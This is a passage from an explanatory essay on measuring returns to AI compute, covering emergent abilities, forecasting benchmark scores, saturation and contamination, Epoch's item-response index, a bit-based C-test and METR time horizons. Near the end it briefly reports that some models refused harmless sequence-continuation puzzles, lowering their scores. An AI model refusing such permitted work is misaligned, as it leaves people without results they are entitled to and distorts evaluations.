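| 5 | 91% | 48% | 43 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94% | 6 | 4.8 |
| 15 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3 | 7.2 |

The gap in points widens for years before it closes, while the gap in logits grows throughout. Percentages suit a buyer who needs a fixed set of tasks done and will tolerate a few failures. Chess has already reached that stage, since a cheap smartphone can beat any world champion. If each failure does serious damage, the difference between 99.7 per cent and near-perfection may matter more than the 43 points did. A small lead can also be decisive when rewards depend on rank, so the frontier developer could keep winning a winner-takes-all contract even as its lead shrank towards zero.

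These theorems concern the distant future, so they can't predict who will lead in five years.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A long argument about the lower end of the S-curve began in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

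On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute. Measurements on this test before PaLM would therefore have shown no returns to compute.

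Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came mostly from the metrics. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities earlier work identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

Suppose three models get each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. On average they get 2.5, 4 and 4.75 digits right, so the second improvement is half the size of the first. But their chances of getting all five digits right are 3, 33 and 77 per cent, so under exact matching the second improvement is larger. Whether the same models show diminishing or increasing returns on the same task therefore depends on the scoring rule.

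Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so they also generated more questions and found that even the small models beat chance. They then made emergence appear in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

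Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They noted that exact matching can make gradual improvement look like a jump, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that loss was already falling while scores stayed flat. But they thought harsh scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because they also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Later work supported them on some tasks. In 2024, Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text. On MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval and the maths problems of GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The threshold remained when they repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics, such as the probability the model gave the correct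 option, so the discontinuity of the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect some real thresholds. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, can't solve the paper's retrieval problem at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. It is unknown how many practical abilities resemble this problem. The dispute is also partly about words. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but improves smoothly under a finer one.

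If a task has a real threshold, returns on it are zero for a long stretch and then positive, which isn't logarithmic. If the threshold comes from the scoring, the shape of returns depends on the scoring method, which the claim of logarithmic returns leaves out.

### Predicting scores from loss or compute

Developers want to predict a large model's scores from the scores of models trained with less compute. The accuracy of these predictions is a direct test of whether returns follow a known curve.

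Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation of a score step by step, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On the science questions of ARC Challenge, the logarithm of that probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Comparing the correct answer only with the other listed options reduced that share to about 40 per cent, and recording only whether the model ranked the correct option first reduced the share further.

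A model's score on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 to 2 per cent, but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.5 to 3 per cent. Its score on the question drops from one to zero, even though it has become better at predicting the right answer.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to classify or showed no trend. Improvement counted as predictable only if it was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A sudden S-curve counted as a failure, so the 39 per cent excludes some tasks on which scores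 improved with scale.

Small changes in method also altered the results. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. Which collection seemed better at a given loss depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or on computer code. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, although the groups used several of the same training collections.

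A group at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion a few months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They rescaled the multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero, and fitted

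−log(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy and A and α differ from benchmark to benchmark. Solved for Q, this is the Gompertz curve that Fogelson and colleagues derived from the loss on each token. Krajewski and colleagues arrived at it because it fitted the data, and say they can't yet explain why it does. When they predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit, the average error was two percentage points. It ranged from half a point on an easy science test to almost six on GSM8K.

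The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method and the ratio of data to parameters fixed, and excluded scores within five points of chance. When they trained on C4 alone, the curve fitted eight benchmarks well, but code and mathematics scores stayed at chance however much compute they used. So the formula can closely describe returns within one training programme without being a general law of compute.

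*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of pass rates on one benchmark were useful when they drew on models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's training compute. When the forecasts relied only on smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves can describe every task, because scores on some tasks plateau or get worse. Its neural network predicted scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for logistic curves. That is a clear improvement, but the logistic curves' error is small enough that they are often a decent approximation.

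Developers may care more about the best result for a given budget than about the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of publicly available models to estimate, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that 98 per cent of models fail to exceed. On all six benchmarks, an S-curve in the logarithm of compute described this score about as well as a much more flexible curve did. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the score was 83 per cent for following instructions, 54 per cent for hard mathematics and 42 per cent for graduate-level science.

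On four of the six benchmarks, a boundary fitted to one period's models also held for the next period's. In mathematics the boundary kept moving up, so the same amount of compute yielded a higher score in each later period. Plotting old and new models together would make some of that improvement look like an effect of compute.

### How a benchmark saturates

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, shows how fast this can happen. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*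 (2026).

The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original tier had 50 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) has 43. The revision addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty answer keys may have caused some of the early models' correct answers to be marked wrong, in which case the 5 per cent score understates what those models could do.

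Taken at face value, the rise is about 6.6 logits. At one logit per tenfold increase, that would require roughly 4 million times the compute. Frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, or about sixfold over those fourteen months. Either ability on these problems rises far more steeply with training compute than in the example, or most of the gain came from better training methods, longer reasoning and changes to the harness (the software around a model during a test). The scores are consistent with either explanation, so they provide little information about returns to any one resource.

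They will provide even less from now on. The successor to a model that scores 97.6 per cent can gain at most 2.4 points, however much more compute it uses. A plot of future scores on this tier would show returns collapsing because the test has a maximum score.

Zhang and colleagues found that saturation also depends on the subject. They estimated the best attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Between the start and end of their data, it rose from 3 to 94 per cent on hard mathematics and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than the mathematics test does. They conclude that small models have come close to the top score in mathematics but are still clearly behind larger ones in knowledge.

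Their own estimates give a different impression in log-odds. By the end of the period, each unit increase in the logarithm of model size raised the log-odds by 0.76 in mathematics and 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. Assuming natural logarithms, doubling a 13-billion-parameter model would raise its best attainable score from 94 to 96 per cent in mathematics and from 52 to 60 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Size matters more for mathematics in log-odds but more for knowledge in percentage points, because mathematics scores are already close to 100 per cent.

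### Faulty questions and leaked answers

A benchmark's true ceiling is often below 100 per cent, because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems in which a model has to repair a fault in real software and automated tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

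That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If the flawed tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than 84 per cent. The real ceiling is uncertain, because a flawed test may reject one correct solution and accept another. The audit concentrated on problems that models failed, where flawed tests are likely to be most common, so its 59.4 per cent rate can't be applied to the other 362 problems.

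OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This contamination raises scores without improving ability. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test and would otherwise solve half of it, it scores 60 per cent instead of 50. On SWE-bench Verified the two faults can reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the published repair can pass a test that rejects other correct repairs. Scores near the top of such a benchmark may therefore reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates it "Flawed".

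Contamination is hard to measure from outside, but Zhang and colleagues devised a test for it. If scores on two benchmarks are both logistic curves in compute, the log-odds on one should be linear in the log-odds on the other. They used scores on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, to predict scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Only models released after the competition could have trained on its questions, so leaked answers should make those models score higher than predicted.

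Across 90 models, the later ones scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues find no clear evidence of contamination but don't rule out a modest effect. The test would also miss contamination that raised scores on both benchmarks.

### Replacing easy tests with hard ones

When a benchmark saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one. SuperGLUE followed GLUE, an early set of language tests, and MMLU-Pro followed MMLU. So on most benchmarks in use at any time, current models score near the middle of the range, where an S-curve is steepest and looks most like a logarithmic line.

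On the one-logit curve, a test that researchers adopt when models score 12 per cent and drop when they score 88 per cent lasts for four tenfold increases, with an average gain of 19 points for each. If researchers then switch to a test that is 4 logits harder, the next four tenfold increases produce the same gains. Someone who saw only charts of these scores would conclude that returns were not fading, even though returns measured on the first test alone would have almost disappeared.

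Designers often go further and choose questions because current models fail them, which makes the starting score too low. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 1,000 questions, and a designer keeps the 500 it happened to get wrong. The model's initial score on the new test is zero by construction. If the designer runs the same model again, and each attempt is independent of the last, it will score about 50 per cent without having improved. Real models are more consistent, so the effect is smaller, but it exaggerates the first gains on any test built this way.

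The bias is larger for the model that the designer used to choose the questions. Wei and colleagues point out that the designers of TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, chose its questions to defeat GPT-3 models, and that no GPT-3 model of any size beat chance on it. Only the largest version of DeepMind's Gopher did, by more than 20 points. Some of that difference may be because the designers had collected GPT-3's mistakes rather than Gopher's.

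### Undoing the distortion

The simplest remedy is to convert percentages to log-odds, which removes the ceiling and the floor. This gives exactly steady returns on the one-logit curve, because that example assumed a logistic curve. If accuracy follows the Gompertz curve instead, it rises by 2.1, 1.3, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 logits across the seven rows of the earlier table, each with 90 times the compute of the last. Returns then diminish at first and become steady only near the top. Zhang and colleagues got good fits with one of these curves and Krajewski and colleagues with the other, so the data don't yet show which conversion is right.

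Counting nines of reliability gives a unit that is meaningful to users. It works well near the ceiling but badly near the floor, where a model that improves from 1 to 10 per cent success gains only 0.04 of a nine. A natural alternative is the average number of tasks per failure, which is 10 at one nine and 100 at two. If nines rise with the logarithm of compute, tasks per failure rise as a power law. A user who wants to know how long a system will run without trouble may prefer tasks per failure, and would then describe the same returns as a power law rather than as logarithmic.

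Both conversions magnify measurement error at the top of the scale. On a test of 43 problems, a model that solves 41 scores 3.0 logits and one that solves 42 scores 3.7. A model that solves all 43 has an infinite score, although its true error rate on similar problems could easily be as high as 7 per cent. Showing 99.9 per cent accuracy (three nines) with reasonable confidence takes about 3,000 problems with no failures.

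Faulty questions distort scores even more. Suppose 5 per cent of the answer keys are wrong, and a model improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent on the sound questions. Its measured score rises only from 94.1 to 94.9 per cent. That is a gain of less than 0.2 logits, compared with 2.3 on the sound questions alone. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their formula with a ceiling below 100 per cent, which helps if the share of faulty questions is known. If researchers estimate the ceiling from the same scores, it is hard to tell whether scores have levelled off because many questions are faulty or because models have stopped improving.

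Harder questions are the only remedy for saturation that adds information, because they separate models that score about the same on an old test. But 50 per cent on a new test reflects a different level of capability from 50 per cent on an old one, so comparing the scores requires an estimate of how much harder the new test is. One approach is to fit all the tests together, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does by modelling each score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty.

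## Composite indices and estimated ability

Benchmarks saturate one at a time, so an index that combines many of them can track models for longer than any single test. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average of benchmark scores. Epoch AI uses a version of item response theory, which estimates model ability and test difficulty together. Epoch's ability estimates rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which makes them the closest existing support for the claim of logarithmic returns.

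### Weighted averages

A weighted average of n tests is

I = w₁ · s₁ + w₂ · s₂ + … + wₙ · sₙ

Here s₁ is the model's percentage on the first test, w₁ is the weight of that test, and the weights add up to 1. The index has a clear meaning for a user whose work matches the mix of tests, since it gives the share of tasks the model would complete. For anyone else, the size of an index point depends on which tests the publisher chose and how it weighted them.

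GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 53 on version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis introduced in September 2026, although the model had not changed. In an index of ten equally weighted tests, replacing just one test can lower a model's score by eight points, if the model scores 95 per cent on the old test and 15 per cent on the new one.

Publishers have good reason to replace tests that most models pass. But a replacement lowers some models' scores more than others', so old scores can't be converted into new ones by subtracting a fixed number. Replacing tests can also change the apparent shape of returns to compute. The table shows three invented models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before.

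| Compute | Easy test | Hard test | Index, 80% weight on the easy test | Index, 20% weight on the easy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 48.4 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 74.0 | 26.0 |
| 100 | 96% | 40% | 84.8 | 51.2 |

Both indices rank the models in the same order. Scores on the first rise by 25.6 points and then 10.8, so returns seem to diminish, while scores on the second rise by 12.4 and then 25.2, so returns seem to increase. A publisher who gave the easy test a weight of about 48 per cent would get two equal gains of 18.5 points and could report logarithmic returns.

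### How overlapping tests put models on one scale

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare people who answered different questions. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, has one equation:

score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and it is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty.

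The equation can compare models that never took the same benchmark if other models link the benchmarks. In this invented example, only Model 2 took both.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | |
| Model 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Model 3 | | 73% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and Benchmark A has a difficulty of 0. Model 1 scores 50 per cent on A, so its ability is 0. Model 2 scores 88 per cent on A, which the curve converts to an ability of 2. Model 2 scores 27 per cent on B, which means its ability is 1 unit below B's difficulty, so B has a difficulty of 3. Model 3 scores 73 per cent on B, which means its ability is 1 unit above B's difficulty, or 4. For the missing scores, the equation predicts about 5 per cent for Model 1 on B and about 98 per cent for Model 3 on A.

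The result depends on the slopes. If B's slope were 2 instead of 1, its difficulty would be 2.5 and Model 3's ability would be 3, which would halve the gap between Models 2 and 3. We can't estimate both B's slope and its difficulty from only one model that took both tests, so a real analysis needs more overlap. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

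### Origin, unit and shifting scores

The equation does not fix the zero point or the unit of the ability scale. Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Dividing all abilities and difficulties by a constant also changes nothing if every slope is multiplied by it. These are the changes that an interval scale permits. To fix both, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a common-sense language test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds of success on WinoGrande by 2.7. An ability of 0 has no deeper meaning. It predicts a score of 50 per cent on WinoGrande, about the same as random guessing, because each question has two options.

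On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Ratios of these scores are not meaningful, but if the differences between them are, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is about six times as large as GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method with rescaled numbers and continuously updated data. Each new fit re-estimates everything, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. In the example above, if a fourth model took both tests and did better on B than its result on A predicted, the fit would lower its estimate of B's difficulty, and therefore its estimate of Model 3's ability. The newest benchmarks are especially likely to cause such revisions. Few models do well on them at first, and the researchers think this leads the method to overestimate their difficulty.

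Item response theory doesn't remove the problem of weights either. It normally uses the result on each question, but those results are unavailable for many benchmarks, so the researchers used each model's average score on each benchmark. They point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the estimates, even though the answers would be the same. They also say their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

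A single ability estimate per model still predicts scores fairly well, explaining 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But the errors differ between model families. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed much the same data and found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

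### Ability and training compute

To relate ability to compute, the researchers used the equation

C = k · ln(F) + b

F is training compute in FLOP, k is the return to compute, and b captures the quality of the training methods. This is Altman's formula with ability as the metric and training compute as the resource. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 2.3 · k units of ability. When the researchers plotted ability against the logarithm of compute, the points fell roughly along a line.

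They estimated k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in a family share algorithms and data. They also estimated it from all the models they had compute figures for.

| Sample | k | Ability gained per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| All models with compute figures | 0.22 | 0.51 |

Each family contributes only four models, which is enough to show that ability rises with compute but not to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. The researchers acknowledge that the true relation might not be linear. The slopes also differ substantially between families. With unchanged methods, closing the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would take about 190 times the compute at LLaMA 2's slope and about 6,300 times at LLaMA 3.1's. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong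 reason to exclude it.

The pooled sample is larger and gives a 95 per cent interval for k of 0.19 to 0.24. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the pooled slope attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. Another analysis, which included release date alongside compute, implies a k of about 0.12, roughly half the pooled figure. This estimate is uncertain too, because compute and release date rise together and a regression can't easily separate their effects.

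Training compute also omits some of the compute developers use. The researchers excluded models they knew to be distilled (trained on the outputs of a larger model) because the larger model's compute doesn't appear in the total. But developers often don't disclose distillation or how much training text they generated with other models. Inference compute is missing as well, and every model in the data that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

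GPT-5 shows how large these other influences can be. It used about a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier. Based on the average slope of the LLaMA families, its ability should have been 0.27 units lower than Grok 4's, but its estimated ability was 0.14 units higher.

### What the logistic curve contributes

The straight line is partly a product of the method. The researchers related ability to scores with a logistic S-curve, and one reason they give is that benchmark scores generally follow an S-curve as compute grows. If every score is a logistic function of the logarithm of compute, any ability they infer from a logistic curve must be linear in that logarithm.

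The finding is still informative. The estimates of ability used no data about compute, and one set of abilities had to fit 38 benchmarks of very different difficulty, so the line could have bent between the easy tests and the hard ones. Fogelson and colleagues cite the finding as support for the view that capability is best measured on a scale linear in the logarithm of compute, but the Gompertz curve they derive would space the models differently.

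The next table applies three curves to the same invented scores. The first step on each scale is set to 1 because the unit is arbitrary.

| Compute | Score | Step in ability, logistic curve | Step in ability, Gompertz curve | Step in ability, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | | | |
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.09 | 1.96 | 0.23 |

Returns are close to logarithmic with the logistic curve and better than logarithmic with the Gompertz curve. With the straight line, they are logarithmic at first and then collapse. The straight line is a plausible choice, because the researchers started from the idea that scores rise linearly with ability between 0 and 100 per cent, and adopted the logistic curve as a smooth approximation.

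Scores on a single test can't show which curve is right, but overlapping tests can help. Suppose the last three models in the table also take a harder test, and the first two score 10 and 50 per cent. If each test can have its own slope, both S-curves fit these results perfectly, but for the third model the logistic curve predicts 92 per cent and the Gompertz curve 86 per cent. The third model's actual score could therefore justify choosing one curve over the other, although a six-point difference is easy to miss when scores come from different organisations that ran the models with different harnesses.

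Even with the right curve, we would have to choose whether to compare abilities by their differences, as with Elo ratings, or by their ratios, as with Bradley-Terry strengths. If we replace each ability C with e^C, ability follows a power law in compute. At the average slope of the LLaMA families, each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies ability by about 1.5.

In both versions, ten times the training compute multiplies a model's odds of success on WinoGrande by about 1.5, and by more on a benchmark with a steeper slope. Researchers can test this claim without deciding which scale is the true measure of ability.

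### The dispute over equal intervals

Psychologists disagree about whether item response models produce interval scales. Advocates of Rasch measurement think they can, if the answers fit a model in which success depends only on ability minus difficulty. They regard this fit as a practical form of conjoint measurement. But the Rasch model requires every test item to have the same slope, and Epoch's equation gives each benchmark its own slope.

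Unequal slopes can make it unclear which of two tests is harder. Suppose one benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2, and another has a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2.2. A model with an ability of 1 scores 27 per cent on the first and under 1 per cent on the second. A model with an ability of 3 scores 73 per cent on the first and 96 per cent on the second. The second benchmark is harder for the weak model and easier for the strong one, so no fixed change in ability can make up for switching tests. People who prefer to let slopes vary can reply that real tests do differ in this way.

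Michell's objection applies to both kinds of model, since each assumes that ability is a quantity. Perrier notes that AI researchers, much like psychologists, have to infer capability from indirect signs such as benchmark results.

Averaging scores adds a problem specific to Epoch's version. If each model solved every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it, its score would be the share of tasks up to that level. The shape of the curve would then depend on how the designers had spread the tasks across levels of difficulty. If they added more tasks of medium difficulty, the models in the middle would appear further apart.

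The distances don't depend heavily on particular benchmarks, which is one reason for some confidence in them. The researchers repeated their analysis 100 times with random selections of benchmarks. Frontier ability rose by a median of 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full data, and 95 per cent of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. But all these fits used the logistic curve, so their agreement is not evidence that the curve is right.

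### Difficulty levels based on people

Epoch's scale depends on the models and benchmarks in its data, and both change quickly. Romero and colleagues anchor their task levels to the human population instead:

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is the base of the logarithm. They do this separately for 18 kinds of capability and knowledge. A language model first rates how much each task demands of each capability, using a published set of criteria. The researchers then calibrate those ratings with human results from sources such as PISA and TIMSS, two international school tests, and UK Biobank, a health study of British adults.

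None of these samples represents the world. Romero and colleagues therefore give a language model the task, a description of the people tested and their success rate, and ask it to estimate how everyone else would do, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. They checked the approach by predicting the results of whole samples from those of subgroups and report low errors for the best prompts. Nobody can check the estimates for the world population in the same way, because no test has a sample that represents it.

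This anchor doesn't change when a new model comes out. But the share of people who can do a task isn't always a good guide to its difficulty. About 5.5 million people, or 0.07 per cent of the world, speak Finnish, which puts a simple conversation in Finnish above level 3 with a base of 10, even though Finnish five-year-olds can hold one. The scale also stops at level 9.9, the level of a task that only one of the world's eight billion people can do. A task that nobody can do has no finite level, so models that surpass all humans at something would need a different scale.

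Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each capability. A task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2 with a base of 10 but at level 2.9 with a base of 5. After calibration, they find that current AI systems stand higher relative to people in knowledge than in other capabilities. Anyone making a claim about returns on these scales would therefore have to specify which capability it concerns, or how to combine all 18.

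### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to avoid both populations. He objects that item response theory can't tell how hard a task is before any system has solved it. His C-test, published in October 2026, revives a test from 1998 in which the examinee has to continue a sequence. He calculates the difficulty of each sequence in bits from the shortest hint that allows a small language model, the reference machine, to continue it correctly:

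difficulty = −log₂ P(hint | sequence) + log₂(tokens used)

P is the probability that the reference machine assigns to the hint given the start of the sequence, so a less probable hint adds more bits. The second term counts the length of the machine's reasoning and answer. Hernández-Orallo uses the lowest total he finds. That makes the difficulty an upper bound, since a hint he didn't try could give a lower total.

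One sequence alternates between Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The examinee sees 13 terms, which include only four of the five tastes. With no hint, the reference machine Qwen3-14B returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste. The hint "basic tastes" didn't help, but "5 basic tastes" did. That hint contributed 31.6 bits to the difficulty and the 1,184 tokens the machine used contributed 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits.

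Another language model wrote 151 such sequences. Hernández-Orallo kept a sequence if its answer was reproducible, no similarly simple rule would continue it differently, and the reference machine could solve it with a hint. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, 51 remained. He gave them to twelve models and defined each model's ability as the difficulty at which its fitted success rate was 50 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, has an ability of 143 bits. Harder sequences had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

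The C-test's scale more plausibly has equal intervals than Epoch's index does. Bits of description add up much as lengths do, because the number of bits in a two-part hint is the number in the first part plus the number needed for the second given the first. Ability is measured in the same unit as difficulty, just as a high jumper's ability can be given in centimetres. The logistic curve only helps to locate the 50 per cent point, so it affects the spacing of the models much less than it does in Epoch's index.

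Hernández-Orallo goes further and suggests that ability in bits may be on a ratio scale. If so, changing the reference machine should change the unit but not the zero point. He compared the abilities of the twelve models under three reference machines. Abilities were about 1.46 times as large under Qwen3-8B as under its larger relative Qwen3-14B, and about the same under Phi-4-reasoning, which is from a different family. The lines relating abilities under each pair of machines missed the origin by only 7, 1 and 3 bits, all compatible with zero.

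He presents this check as tentative, and it is weaker than the close fit suggests. Two of the twelve models have abilities near zero under every machine, which helps pull the lines through the origin. Without them, the offsets are still compatible with zero but more uncertain. Proportionality also can't establish that the intervals are equal. If one machine's abilities are 1.46 times another's, their squares are also proportional, with a factor of 2.13, so squared bits would pass the same check. The case for using bits rather than squared bits depends on how description lengths add.

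The sample of hard sequences is also small. Only ten have a difficulty above 190 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of those ten in most of its attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 3 to 56 per cent. Hernández-Orallo counted refusals as failures. Before he let Anthropic's models pass requests to other models, the sequences they refused at least once had a median difficulty of 176 bits, compared with 45 for the rest. Some scores on hard sequences may therefore reflect safety filters more than ability.

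The test covers only one type of problem, framed mostly in terms of Western culture. Even so, its ability estimates correlate at 0.87 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the ten models that appear in both. Because there are so few models, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.53 to 0.97.

A logarithm is built into this scale too. A blind search through possible descriptions takes up to about 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of n bits, so each doubling of its computing time lets it solve problems one bit harder. Language models don't search blindly, and Hernández-Orallo leaves to future work whether their ability in bits also rises with the logarithm of training or inference compute.

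## Task length and money as metrics

Minutes and dollars are both ratio scales in Stevens's classification. The size of a minute or a dollar doesn't depend on any AI test, whereas the size of an index point or a logit depends on the models and tests researchers used to calculate it. But a model that handles tasks twice as long, or earns twice as much, isn't necessarily twice as intelligent, so these units don't by themselves settle the arguments about how to space a scale of intelligence.

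### From human minutes to a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, regardless of how long the model takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against the common mistake of reading the result as the time an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) can work unattended.

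Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method:

1. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours, and the longest task takes 30.
2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where the researchers had no usable timing, they estimated the length.
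3. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's time horizon.

The curve is

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is Epoch's equation with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, whereas METR takes it from people.

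Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour would therefore succeed at about 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and, on the same curve, 20 per cent of five-hour tasks. The 50 per cent horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

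### Equal multiples and equal gains

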